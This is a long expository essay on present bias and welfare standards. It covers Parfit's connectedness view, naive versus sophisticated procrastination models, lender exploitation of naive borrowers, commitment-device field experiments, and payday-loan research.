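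People also seem to discount the future more than connectedness could justify. In one of Bartels and Rips's studies, students' choices implied an average discount factor of 0.84 a year over the first seven years. At that rate, a benefit five years away keeps about 42% of its value. Other students, however, rated the fictional characters as about 85% connected over five years. The comparison is rough, because it involves different people and because money can earn interest. But it suggests that even someone who accepts Parfit's argument should consider much ordinary impatience excessive.

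### The case for equal concern

Defenders of temporal neutrality hold that a person should care equally about all parts of their life. Their simplest argument is that every part of a person's future is equally theirs. Parfit replies that this is true but trivial. In one sense all of a person's relatives are equally their relatives, but distant cousins don't have the same claim to an inheritance as children do.

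The philosopher David Brink relies instead on compensation. Someone who gives up a pleasure now for a greater one later gets something in return, unlike someone who makes a sacrifice for a stranger. On this view continuity is enough, because it ensures that the person who bears the loss also gets the benefit. Parfit insists that connectedness matters too, and a follower of his could reply that compensation also comes in degrees. But that reply relies on the judgement about degrees that Brink would reject, so it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share that judgement.

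Meghan Sullivan argues in *Time Biases* (2018) that it is arbitrary to prefer a lesser good merely because it comes sooner. This is a good argument against β, which discounts a good only because it is not immediate. It is less effective against Parfit, who grants for the sake of argument that timing alone cannot matter and offers connectedness as a different reason to discount the future. Much then depends on whether a person's identity changes over time, which a LessWrong *Book review* of Sullivan's work calls a key issue.

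Christine Korsgaard objects to Parfit by appealing to what action requires. A person has one body and must decide what to do with it, and most things worth doing take time. Anyone who chooses a career or a friendship already treats their later self as the person who will carry it on, which makes it hard to regard next year's self as someone else. The objection has less force for the boy, since his smoking is not part of any project that the old man will have to finish. But it does show that people partly create their own connectedness by sticking to their intentions. The standard would therefore give the least weight to the future selves of people who keep abandoning their plans, although they may need the most protection.

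Personal growth causes a similar difficulty. Lenman (2009), in *The Politics of the Self*, proposes that people should make choices they could justify to themselves at other times. He imagines Derek, a teenage neo-Nazi who later becomes a humane liberal. The two Dereks share few beliefs or ambitions, so the connectedness standard would discount the older one's welfare when judging what the teenager should do. Yet it is hard to see why Derek's well-being should count for less after he has changed for the better. Lenman lets the older Derek dismiss the teenager's objections as unreasonable, which judges the two selves by the quality of their values rather than their similarity.

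## Allowing for whether people foresee their own bias

The fruit owner eats early regardless of how they expect to behave later, because each fruit is a separate decision. Other decisions do depend on those expectations, such as whether it makes sense to put off a chore today, which depends on when the person expects to do it instead. Two people with the same β but different expectations can therefore fare very differently.

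### A report to write and a film to see

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, show this with two examples. In both, β = 1/2 and δ = 1, and the local cinema shows a better film each Saturday for four weeks. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13.

In one example, a person has to write a report for work on one of the four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The report is worth the same whenever they finish it, so they would do best to write it in week 1, when the film they miss is worth the least to them, at 3.

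A naive person compares a cost of 3 now with half of 5 next week, which is 2.5, and puts the report off. They put it off again in week 2, when they compare 5 with half of 8, and in week 3, when they compare 8 with half of 13. They write it in week 4 and miss the film worth 13. Each time they put it off, they believe they will write it the following Saturday.

A sophisticated person works backwards. They know that in week 3 they would put the report off, so in week 2 they compare 5 now with half of 13 later. Since 6.5 is more than 5, they will write it in week 2. Knowing this, they put it off in week 1, because half of 5 is less than 3.

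In the other example, the person has a coupon for one film and can't afford another. The naive person expects to wait for the last film, which is worth 6.5 to them from a distance. The films in weeks 1 and 2 are worth only 3 and 5, so the person skips both. The film in week 3 is worth 8, so they go.

The sophisticated person foresees that they would give in and go in week 3. So in week 2 they would compare 5 now with half of 8, and go. In week 1 they foresee that too, so they compare 3 now with half of 5, and use the coupon on the worst film of the month.

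| Person | Writes the report | Cost | Sees the film | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Week 1 | 3 | Week 4 | 13 |
| Sophisticated | Week 2 | 5 | Week 1 | 3 |
| Naive | Week 4 | 13 | Week 3 | 8 |

By the long-run criterion, the sophisticated person loses 2 on the report compared with the best choice, and the naive person loses 10. On the film, the sophisticated person loses 10 and the naive person loses 5.

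The same two outcomes fail the Pareto test. Every self of the naive report writer would have been better off writing the report in week 2, and every self of the sophisticated film-goer would have been better off waiting for week 4. The other two outcomes are Pareto efficient. Psychological connectedness hardly fades in four weeks, so weighting by it gives nearly the same losses as W.

### Who can be severely harmed

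O'Donoghue and Rabin generalise these examples to any activity that a person must do exactly once before a deadline. Suppose no cost or reward can be larger than X. The most that anyone can then lose, measured by W, is 2X. They prove that the worst possible losses are:

| | Sophisticated | Naive |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cost, later reward | X(1 − β)/β | 2X |
| Immediate reward, later cost | 2X | X(1 − β)/β |

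As β approaches 1, the limit X(1 − β)/β approaches zero, while the limit 2X stays the same. At β = 0.9, for example, the first limit is only X/9. A mild bias can therefore do serious harm only to naive people when costs are immediate, and only to sophisticated people when rewards are immediate.

To see how a mild bias can do so much harm, suppose β = 0.9 and a task takes 1 unit of effort today, with the effort growing by 10% a day until a deadline in thirty days. Doing it tomorrow seems to take 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 units, slightly less than 1, so the naive person waits every day and ends up doing 17.4 units of work. The sophisticated person would accept a delay of one day but not two, since 0.9 × 1.21 is more than 1, so they do the task today or tomorrow, with at most 1.1 units of effort.

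Now suppose the person faces a treat instead of a task, and its value grows at the same rate. The naive person plans to wait for 17.4 but gives in one day early and gets 15.9. The sophisticated person knows they will give in on the second-to-last day, so they see no point in waiting on the day before that. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so they take the treat immediately and get 1.

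Awareness hurts here because it makes resisting look pointless. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that, in general, foreseeing your own lapses helps if it makes giving in today look worse and hurts if it makes giving in look less bad. A smoker who knows they will not quit next week has more reason to quit now. Someone who is sure they will eventually become addicted may decide they might as well start.

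By the same rule, awareness can help even when rewards are immediate. Suppose β = 1/2, three weekly films are worth 6, 11 and 21, and the person has two coupons, which they must use in different weeks. The naive person sees the first film, planning to save the other coupon for the third. But in week 2 they value the second film at 11 and the third, discounted by β, at 10.5, so they use the coupon then, for a total of 17. The sophisticated person foresees that using a coupon in week 1 would lead them to miss the best film. They skip the first film as a way of committing themselves to use their coupons on the last two, for a total of 32.

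The unravelling in the treat example requires someone to reason flawlessly through thirty steps. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that a little uncertainty about one's future behaviour would weaken the unravelling, and they think that being aware of one's bias helps in most situations, including addiction. The naive result is also open to doubt, because people might learn from repeated delays. But people who know that they usually underestimate how long projects take still underestimate the current one.

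### Small mistakes about oneself

Most people are probably somewhere between fully naive and sophisticated. In the growing-cost example, suppose someone with β = 0.9 believes that their future β will be 0.92. They expect to do the task tomorrow, because 0.92 × 1.1 is 1.012, which makes further delay not worthwhile. So they wait today, and make the same mistake every day until the deadline. An error of 0.02 raises the cost from at most 1.1 to 17.4. If they had expected a future β of 0.905, they would have behaved exactly like the sophisticated person.

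In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) consider tasks with no deadline. They prove that in any given situation, a small enough error in predicting one's own future bias does no harm. But for any error, however small, there is some situation in which the person puts off a worthwhile task forever.

They also show that having more options can harm naive people. Suppose a naive person has β = 0.9 and δ very close to 1. A simple investment plan takes 1 unit of effort to set up and then brings in 0.2 every day. Putting it off for a day reduces the felt effort by 0.1 but loses 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of felt benefit, so they set it up at once. Now suppose their employer had also offered a better plan that takes 10 units of effort and brings in 1 a day. Putting that off for a day reduces the felt effort by 1 and loses only 0.9 of felt benefit. Each day they intend to set up the better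 plan tomorrow, so they never set up either one.

The extra plan is an improvement by Sugden's opportunity standard but a large loss by the long-run criterion. Someone without present bias, however, would have gained from it.

### How lenders profit from naive borrowers

Lenders can design loan contracts to exploit borrowers. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, study lenders who compete for borrowers and know how present-biased those borrowers are. A borrower takes out a loan in period 0 and repays it in periods 1 and 2. The loan is for something they will enjoy later, such as a house, so the period-0 self serves as the imagined planner in the long-run criterion.

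Suppose repaying an amount x reduces the borrower's enjoyment by x²/2, with β = 1/2, δ = 1 and no interest. The best loan is 2, repaid in two instalments of 1. A sophisticated borrower gets this loan because lenders compete to offer what the borrower wants, and the borrower correctly predicts how they will repay.

A naive borrower gets a larger loan of 3 and can repay it in two ways. The baseline terms are very cheap, at 1.73 in period 1 and nothing afterwards. The borrower can instead pay 1 in period 1 and 2 in period 2, so putting off 0.73 of the first payment means owing 2 later.

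In period 0 the borrower expects to keep to the baseline. But in period 1, the burden of the baseline is 1.73²/2 = 1.5, and the burden of the alternative also seems to be 1/2 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.5, so even a tiny incentive makes them switch. The lender would lose money on the baseline but breaks even on the alternative. If it had no competitors, it could lend less on the same repayment terms and keep the difference.

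The table shows how each self values the outcomes, ignoring anything that later selves still enjoy from what the loan paid for.

| Loan and repayments | Period-0 self | Period-1 self | Period-2 self |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the naive borrower expects: 3, then 1.73 and 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| What the naive borrower gets: 3, then 1 and 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Sophisticated borrower: 2, then 1 and 1 | 1 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

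Naive borrowers take on too much debt because they underestimate what it will cost them. They get the same contract however slightly they overestimate their self-control, so foreseeing nearly all of their bias doesn't protect them. Underestimating their self-control does them no harm in this model.

Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that small mistakes about oneself often cause large losses. But a single loan like the one in the example above causes a serious loss only when the bias is strong. If β is 0.9, the naive borrower gets 0.994 instead of 1, a loss of 0.6%.

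Heidhues and Kőszegi compare the cheap baseline to credit cards that charge no interest if customers pay in full within a month, but charge it on every purchase if they leave even $1 unpaid. They propose banning penalties that are out of proportion to the amount deferred. Lenders would then have to set a single interest rate for moving repayments from one period to the next. Sophisticated borrowers would lose nothing, because a rate that doubles any deferred amount exactly offsets a β of 1/2. Borrowers who are only slightly naive would do almost as well.

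Very naive borrowers could still misjudge how much they will defer, so Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest adding a cap on interest rates if many borrowers are this naive. If lenders can't tell who is naive, the ban also makes sophisticated borrowers worse off. Without it, they choose the same contract as naive borrowers and keep to its cheap baseline terms, which the naive borrowers' penalties pay for. The ban still raises total welfare as long as the naive borrowers are not too naive.

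### Why longer contracts may do less harm

These results come from a model with three periods. In *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) allow any number of periods and reach a more optimistic conclusion. In their model, a consumer signs a contract that sets how much they can spend in each period. As the contract gets longer, the welfare loss from a naive consumer's bias shrinks towards zero.

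Firms use the same method as before. Each period, the contract offers a baseline of spending very little now in return for a lot at the end, and an alternative of spending more now and less later. The consumer always expects to choose the baseline next time, but chooses the alternative when the time comes. Each switch postpones the sacrifice by one period, until it reaches the last period. The consumer therefore spends as a patient person would in every period but the last, which they value at β times its proper weight. In a long contract, underweighting the last period has little effect on the consumer's overall welfare.

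A sophisticated consumer does worse. They know they won't keep to the baseline, so they sign a rigid contract that suits the self who signs it. That self wants extra spending immediately, and the first period always remains important. The table shows how far each consumer falls short of the highest possible W when β = 1/2, δ = 0.9, the interest rate exactly offsets δ, and spending c gives utility √c.

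| Length of contract | Naive consumer | Sophisticated consumer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 periods | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 periods | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| 30 periods | 0.06% | 3.6% |

Sophisticated borrowers do better in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model because they sign the loan contract before they can spend anything. Here they sign when the first period's spending is already immediate.

Gottlieb and Zhang's proof assumes that δ is below 1 and that utility has an upper limit, though they say the second assumption can be relaxed considerably. The economic assumptions are more restrictive. The firm needn't know how naive consumers are, but it must know their β. Otherwise, less biased people would take contracts meant for more biased ones and stick to the baseline, which would bankrupt the firm.

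The result also requires that consumers deal with only one firm at a time, though they can switch firms. If they can borrow elsewhere to get through the lean periods of the baseline, the firm can no longer offer that baseline, and the loss remains however long the contract lasts. Gottlieb and Zhang give credit cards as an example of a market where people can use several firms at once.

It also requires the contract to be about something pleasant. If the contract is about effort, the naive person keeps pushing some of the work into the next period, and acts even less patiently than a sophisticated person would. If the firm rather than the consumer has the bargaining power, the outcome is efficient in the long run, but the firm takes more than all of the gain, so the consumer ends up worse off than if they had refused the contract.

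Gottlieb and Zhang say their result can mean either that long contracts don't need to be regulated to address present bias or that the usual models leave out something important. The second reading seems more plausible for consumer credit, where loans are often short and people can borrow from several lenders.

### Scoring the life a person expects or the life they get

Naive people don't foresee their own present bias, so the future they expect differs from the one they get, and anyone applying a welfare standard has to choose which of the two to evaluate. The long-run criterion is applied to the actual future, since the first step is to predict what people will do. Connectedness can also be applied to the actual future, by weighting what people go through at later stages of life.

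The choice is harder for the Pareto test, which is meant to judge outcomes by each self's own view. Suppose a regulator could move the naive borrower onto the sophisticated borrower's contract. All three selves in the table would gain in actual outcomes. But the period-0 self expects 1.5 from the exploitative contract and would get only 1 from the fair one, so it loses by its own forecast. Heifetz and colleagues found the same problem with the naive child and the chore.

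If looking forward to something is itself enjoyable, as in the view that Caplin and Leahy trace to Jevons, a false hope gives real pleasure while it lasts. The naive film-goer had two weeks of looking forward to the best film. This pleasure is a reason to score expectations, but we can count it as part of the actual path, along with the disappointment. Treating the forecast as if it had come true would let a lender raise a borrower's measured welfare just by making promises that the borrower will never collect on.

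*Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis* (Asheim 2008) also evaluates what people actually do, but it uses the selves' preferences at a different set of points. It compares strategies, which are plans for what to do in every situation that might arise. One strategy is better than another if it is at least as good for the self at every point where the person could have a decision to make, and better for the self at some point.

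The example is a task that lowers utility by 1 when done and raises it by 5 in the next period, with β = 1/2 and δ = 0.8. Doing it now is worth 1, doing it next period is worth 1.2 and never doing it is worth 0. The person would like to put it off exactly once. Asheim looks for a strategy that is the same in every period until the task is done. For a sophisticated person, this strategy is to do the task with a 50% chance each period, which makes acting now and waiting equally attractive.

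Asheim models naivety as a mistaken belief that today's preferences might last into the next period. A person who thinks there is a 25% chance of this does the task with a probability of only one-third each period. At 50% or more, they never do it. If we value each strategy by what the person actually does, then whenever the task is still undone, the sophisticated strategy is worth 1, the 25% case about 0.90, and never doing the task 0. All the selves who still face the task therefore agree that naivety is harmful, and this conclusion doesn't require setting β aside.

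This avoids a flaw in the ordinary Pareto test. Suppose we compare doing the task in period 1 with doing it in period 2. In period 2, a self who has already done it enjoys the benefit while the other is doing the work. In period 3, the advantage is reversed. These selves' preferences differ only because they have inherited different pasts, and Asheim thinks these selves should have no say in the decision.

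This approach ignores the losses of some selves. In the two-day fruit tree example, it approves of an owner who buys a locked gate on day 0, even though the day-1 self loses, because that self has nothing left to decide. Under the ordinary Pareto test, that self's loss would be enough to withhold approval. Asheim's version therefore favours choices made in advance whenever a commitment device is available. Anyone who rejects the long-run criterion for favouring such choices should be equally wary of it.

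### When telling people about their bias helps

Learning about their own bias can make people better or worse off. The report writer would save 8 by learning about it in week 1, while the film-goer would lose 5. The borrower in Heidhues and Kőszegi's example would gain 0.5, but only if they learned their exact β or came to overestimate their bias; a warning that made them slightly less naive would have no effect.

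Whether sophisticated people save more than naive people depends on how strongly they want to keep their spending steady. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, measure this with a parameter θ (theta), which is higher the more a person dislikes uneven spending. They prove that a sophisticated person saves at least as large a share of their wealth as a naive person if θ is 1 or more, and no larger a share if θ is below 1. The two save the same share at θ = 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility.

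Knowing that your later selves will overspend affects saving in two ways. It makes saving seem less worthwhile, because they will spend much of the money too soon. But it also makes saving seem more necessary, because the last of them will be left with so little. For a person with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 who spreads a fixed sum over three periods, the shares saved in the first period are:

| Value of θ | Naive | Sophisticated |
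|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 31.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 58.6% | 58.9% |

At θ = 0.5, awareness also lowers W, by about 0.8%. At θ = 2 it raises W very slightly. Groneck and colleagues mention that awareness campaigns might complement financial incentives to save if sophisticated people reliably saved more. Their result holds for any pattern of discounting, and they report that Maxted (2023) found the same dividing line in a model with an infinite future. But their result doesn't hold when people have uncertain wages or can't borrow freely, as is true of many of the people a savings campaign would be meant to reach.

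Gottlieb and Zhang go further and conclude that learning the truth harms a consumer who has access to long contracts. That conclusion depends on judging welfare by W. In the thirty-period example, with an income of 1 per period, the first self values the sophisticated consumer's contract at 5.49 and what the naive consumer actually gets at 5.29, so an economist who judged by the first self's utility would want to tell the naive consumer the truth. The Pareto test would not settle the question, because later selves prefer the naive consumer's path.

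The case for telling people about their bias is much stronger if they can also do something about it. Suppose the film-goer can exchange the coupon in week 1 for a nonrefundable ticket to the last film. A naive person sees no need to and ends up with 8. A sophisticated person would get only 3 without this option. They make the exchange because the last film's discounted value in week 1 is 6.5, which is more than 3, and they get the full 13.

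## Checking the theory against commitment experiments

The film-goer who foresees their bias exchanges the coupon and gains from it. If the long-run self has authority, real people who know about their bias should likewise accept commitment devices, and accepting them should raise W. Economists have tested this by offering people contracts that only remove options or add penalties, which someone without present bias would normally refuse.

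### Savings accounts in the Philippines

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, and 202 people (28%) opened it.

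After a year, people assigned to the offer had increased their savings by 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group had. That was about 81% of the average balance before the experiment, but the estimate is imprecise. A third group received only a visit encouraging them to save, and the difference in average savings between the offer group and this group was not statistically significant. But people assigned to the offer were 5.6 percentage points more likely than the encouraged group to have increased their savings, so encouragement doesn't explain the whole effect. Half of the new accounts never received a second deposit.

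Women whose answers to hypothetical questions about money showed present bias were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account. This is weak support for the theory, since the result was significant only at the 10% level. Similar questions about rice and ice cream did not significantly predict who would open the account, and present bias made little difference among men.

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested a contract that, unlike a lock, required people to deposit money. The sample was 913 people in the same part of the Philippines. Bank marketers offered a free account and help with a savings plan to everyone they could reach, then offered half of the sample the chance to make the plan binding. Clients who accepted had to pay a fixed instalment every week or two, and if they fell three instalments behind, they paid a penalty to charity. They chose the penalty themselves,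 subject to a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos.

Of the 423 people who received this offer, 114 accepted. The offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, nearly three times the effect of a lock like the one in the earlier experiment. But 63 of the 114 (55%) defaulted, typically losing about a day's wage. For 31 of them, the penalty took everything they had deposited.

Bad luck explains only some of the defaults. More than half of the defaulters stopped right after the opening deposit, far more than the rate of reported emergencies could account for. Four-fifths of clients had chosen the smallest penalty allowed. John suggests that many were partially naive and chose penalties too weak to change their behaviour.

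The fruit tree example shows how this does harm. Suppose the owner with β = 0.4 can set a fine for eating the first fruit early. On day 1, eating it is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.4, so any fine above 0.1 will make them wait. An owner who thinks their future β will be 0.45 expects a fine just above 0.05 to be enough. If they set that fine, they eat the fruit on day 1 anyway and pay it, ending up with slightly less than 0.45 instead of 0.5. The failed contract is bad by all three standards, because W falls, the day-0 and day-1 selves both lose, and the day-2 self gains nothing.

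Defaults probably had causes besides naivety. Clients with less say over household decisions were also more likely to default, perhaps because they found that setting money aside every week caused arguments at home.

### Health and work

*Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health* (Bai, Handel and colleagues, 2021) studied care for high blood pressure in India. John reports that about 14% of people accepted an offer to pay for preventive doctor's visits in advance, and only 34% of those who accepted attended even one. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Bai and colleagues used these choices to estimate both β and people's beliefs about it. Bai and colleagues concluded that many people were partially naive and that the contracts probably harmed them. Their estimates assume that nobody accepted by mistake or out of politeness.

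An offer may do good even if most of the people who accept it fail. Giné, Karlan and Zinman invited Filipino smokers to deposit money for six months, which they would lose if they then failed a nicotine test. Two-thirds of those who accepted failed, but Laibson reports that the offer raised the proportion of smokers who quit by 3 percentage points, and that the effect was still there at twelve months.

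Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan had much better results with data-entry workers, who could choose a daily target and receive half pay if they missed it. The experimenters set the size of the penalty, and workers chose cautious targets. The table compares these contracts, using figures that John collected.

| Contract | Accepted | Followed through | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings locked until a goal | 28% | 50% made a second deposit | Savings stay locked |
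| Fixed savings instalments | 27% | 45% completed the plan | 150–300 pesos |
| Deposit lost after a failed nicotine test | 11% | 34% passed | The deposit |
| Doctor's visits paid for in advance | 14% | 34% attended at least one | 90–135 rupees |
| Half pay below an output target | 36% | 97% met the target | Half the day's earnings |

Commitment has also helped some people exercise. *Commitment Lotteries Promote Physical Activity Among Overweight Adults* reports that people who committed to weekly lottery deadlines were more likely than a control group to reach their goal of two gym visits a week. Fewer of them reached it later unless they also had a long-term deadline. But a lottery offers a prize, so someone without present bias might want to enter too.

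### Awareness or noise

Carrera and colleagues tested whether people accept commitment because they know about their bias. They recruited 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest and offered them a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least 12 times over the next four weeks. Although the second option could never pay more, 49% chose it. When the target was 8 visits, 64% chose it, and when it was 16, 32% did.

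Participants could also choose to receive the $80 only if they visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted each contract. No self-control problem would give the same person a reason to want both a contract for more visits and one for fewer at the same threshold. Yet nearly half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted the matching contract for fewer. People who accepted one contract were also more likely than others to accept its opposite.

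Participants don't seem to have simply misread the question, since those who expected to make many visits thought they were more likely to meet the higher target and less likely to stay below it. Carrera and colleagues conclude that some participants misjudged what the contracts were worth, or just liked to say yes. One weakness of the test is that, in the first two of its three waves, the contract choices together had at most a 1% chance of taking effect. People may make fewer mistakes when their choice is certain to count.

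The researchers also showed randomly chosen participants a graph of their past visits. In the later waves, they added that gym members tend to overestimate how often they will go. This fuller version lowered people's forecasts and reduced demand for the more-visits contracts by 8 percentage points. If accepting a contract were a good sign of awareness, demand should have risen.

Awareness of present bias can reduce demand for commitment because commitment removes flexibility. Suppose a gym visit gives a person a later benefit worth $8, and the effort costs them anything from $0 to $10 on the day, with every amount equally likely. They expect their future β to be 0.8, so they expect to go whenever the effort costs less than $6.40. In advance, they want to go whenever it costs less than $8. A contract that forced them to go would gain them an average of 80 cents on the 16% of days when the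 cost falls between those two amounts. But it would lose them an average of $1 on the 20% of days when the cost is above $8, so they are right to refuse it even though they know they are biased.

A penalty of $1, charged later if they don't go, lets them skip the worst days, but they have to pay for it. Accepting this contract would cost them an average of 16 cents a day if they expect a β of 0.9 and 29 cents if they expect a β of 0.6, because people who think they are more biased expect to pay more often.

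Mistakes can instead raise demand for commitment. If only 5% of people want a contract but everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, 14% will accept it. A researcher who treated acceptance as awareness would estimate nearly three times the true figure.

People also accept commitment for other reasons. In John's experiment, those who faced strong financial demands from relatives and friends were more likely to accept a savings lock, perhaps to protect their money from those demands. In *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices*, 53% of pupils took part when they were enrolled unless they opted out, and 36% when they had to opt in, although their self-control presumably didn't depend on how the choice was presented. In the laboratory study *Conquering the inner couch potato*, people's choices were more consistent with a wish to maximise their motivation than with an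 expectation that their willpower would fail.

So it is unsurprising that studies disagree about who accepts commitment. John asked people how they would ideally spread ten restaurant vouchers over two years, and how many they would be tempted to use in the first year. Among present-biased people, those who reported more temptation were less likely to sign up for instalments. This fits the theory that sophisticated people avoid contracts too weak to help them, but only about 17% of the sample counted as present-biased. Kaur and colleagues found that present-biased workers were more likely to choose commitment, but only after trying the contracts repeatedly.

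### Paying to change one's own behaviour

A better measure of awareness is how much people would pay for an incentive that changes what they do. Suppose someone expects to visit the gym 8 times without an incentive and 9 times if they get $1 per visit. If they expect no present bias, the incentive is worth about $8.50 to them. They get $8 for visits they would have made anyway, and gain about 50 cents from the extra visit once they allow for the effort. If they would pay $10.50, the other $2 is what they would pay to make their future self exercise more. Carrera and colleagues call this the behaviour change premium. For each dollar added to the incentive, it is approximately

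(1 − β̃)(b + p + Δ/2) × (extra visits per dollar)

Here β̃ is the β the person expects to have, b is the later benefit of a visit, p is the existing incentive and Δ is the increase. With β̃ = 0.8, b = $9.50, p = 0 and Δ = $1, the premium is 0.2 × $10 × 1 = $2. A person who expects no present bias has a premium of zero.

Asking people how much they value an incentive has an advantage over asking a yes-or-no question, because errors can cancel out. If people are as likely to overvalue the incentive as to undervalue it, the average remains accurate.

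On average, the gym members would pay $18.30 for an incentive of $1 a visit, although they expected to earn only $12.92 from it. Some of that excess may reflect a liking for any offer, since even people who expected no change in their behaviour overpaid for the first dollar. Excluding the first dollar, the premium averaged $1.20 per dollar of incentive, or $1.78 for each extra visit, and was close to zero among people who expected no change. The fuller information raised the premium by $1.36, as it should if the premium measures awareness.

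Carrera and colleagues estimate an average β of 0.55 and an average expected β of 0.84 from these valuations and from forecast and actual visits. So people knew about some of their bias but underestimated it. Without any incentive, they forecast 11.5 visits but made 7.2.

The estimates also let us judge the contracts by the long-run criterion. Among people who wanted the 12-visit contract, being assigned it increased visits by about 3.5. Each extra visit raised W by at most (1 − β)b, or $4.39, so the total gain was at most about $15. But 35% of those who accepted missed the target and lost $80, an average loss of $28 per person. In the full model, the net loss is $18.69, partly because people put off going and then had to cram in visits at the end. Someone else can use the forfeited money, so Carrera and colleagues find a modest gain for society as a whole. Paying everyone a small amount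 per visit would increase exercise by the same amount more efficiently.

### The commitment puzzle

Few companies advertise commitment, and even in experiments people often want it only when it is free. Laibson reports that when Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger let people commit to a division of work between two dates, 48 of 80 did so, but few would pay for it.

Laibson's puzzle is that three facts seem incompatible: people are present-biased, many institutions impose rules that seem designed to help with self-control (such as graded homework, intermediate deadlines and mortgages with fixed repayments), and these institutions rarely advertise the rules. If people were sophisticated about their bias, they would want such rules and firms would promote them, whereas naive people would avoid the rules.

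Laibson's answer is that people often choose an institution by how satisfied others are with it, without predicting how they themselves would behave there. Suppose effort e costs a worker e²/2 now and earns them e later. With β = 1/2, a worker who is free to choose picks e = 1/2 and gets 0.375 by the long-run criterion. At a firm that requires e = 1, the worker gets 0.5. A naive applicant expects to work hard at either firm, so they see no value in the strict rules. But they will still join the strict firm if its workers report being happier, so the firm can advertise its satisfied workers and has no reason to advertise its rules. Laibson calls this "private paternalism".

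This explanation works best for jobs, where many people can report on consequences that arrive soon. It is weaker for saving and health, where the benefits may take decades to appear. People may also ignore the reports because they think they are different from the people making them. Laibson cites an experiment by Fedyk (2017) in which participants had an estimated β of 0.82 but put other people's β at 0.87 and their own at 1.03.

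If he is right, low demand for commitment doesn't show that people would be worse off with it. But a rule's popularity doesn't independently confirm the long-run criterion, because his model assumes that people's reports measure utility with β left out.

### Which selves approved

Accepting a contract is some evidence that the earlier self approves of it. The long-run criterion also requires an estimate of what the later benefits are worth, and of the gym and instalment experiments, only the gym experiment provides one. John calculates that the 51 successful savers could have compensated the 63 defaulters if each saver had gained more than 223 pesos, about 8% of their average savings goal. A gain of that size seems plausible, but this calculation weighs some clients' gains against other clients' losses, and the savers' gains don't help the later selves of a client who defaulted.

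To apply the Pareto test, we also need to know whether the self who has to go without would agree to the commitment. The instalment experiment offers a little evidence, because clients signed first and paid their opening deposit a week later. Of the 159 people who signed, 45 never paid. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have been short of cash. Among those who paid their instalments, we can't tell who would have preferred to be released. An experimenter could find out by offering to sell them a release on the day an instalment was due.

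None of these results can separate the connectedness standard from the long-run criterion, because the experiments lasted only weeks or months.

Evidence of what people thought of the commitment afterwards is mostly indirect. In the first Philippine experiment, 110 accounts reached their chosen date within a year, and the owners of 109 renewed them. That suggests they didn't regret the lock, although many had little money in the account. J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* describes a follow-up survey in which the account led women who had favoured present consumption to describe themselves as disciplined savers. This is closer to asking them directly, but a woman could think of herself as disciplined without being glad of the restriction.

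John offered instalment clients the contract again. Of those who had defaulted, 71% declined, as did 35% of those who had completed their plan, some of whom may have had nothing else to save for. Clients made this choice, too, before any new instalment was due, so it can't settle whether choices made in advance should prevail. But they now knew what the contract was like, and most of those it had harmed didn't want it again.

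## Judging payday loan rules with an experiment and a model

A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday. It typically costs $15 for every $100 borrowed over two weeks, so someone who keeps $100 outstanding for a year pays $391 in fees. The borrower leaves a post-dated check for the loan plus the fee. After repaying, they can take out another loan immediately, and most do.

A borrower who keeps renewing a loan may be putting off something unpleasant, like the naive report writer, or may have no better way to get through a bad month. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020) set out to measure how much each reason matters and to judge payday lending rules accordingly. The published version (2022) reaches the same policy conclusions.

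### The Indiana experiment

From January to March 2019, the researchers surveyed customers at 41 Indiana stores of a large payday lender. The average participant had just borrowed $373, earned about $34,000 a year and had taken out more than five loans from that lender in the previous six months.

Participants first estimated the chance that they would take out another payday loan in the next eight weeks. The survey then described a reward of $100, payable in about twelve weeks, for anyone who took out no payday loan during those eight weeks. Participants estimated their chance of borrowing again if offered this reward, and chose repeatedly between the reward and various guaranteed sums payable at the same time. They also put a value on a coin flip for $100, which measured their dislike of risk.

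A computer then assigned 44% of them the reward, 54% nothing and 2% one of the options they had chosen. A state database showed which of them later borrowed from any lender.

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Forecast chance of borrowing, no reward | 70% |
| Actual chance of borrowing, no reward | 74% |
| Forecast chance of borrowing, with reward | 50% |
| Actual chance of borrowing, with reward | 70% |
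| Value placed on the $100 reward | $52 |
| Value placed on a coin flip for $100 | $42 |

These figures come from 1,205 of the 13,191 people who took out loans at those stores on survey days. Most of the others never started the survey. The researchers also excluded people who failed attention checks, gave inconsistent answers, or valued either the reward or the coin flip at $160 or more. Someone desperate to stop borrowing might value a $100 reward that highly, strange as the answer is. The remaining participants had similar incomes, credit scores and loan sizes to the lender's other customers.

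### From forecasts to naivety

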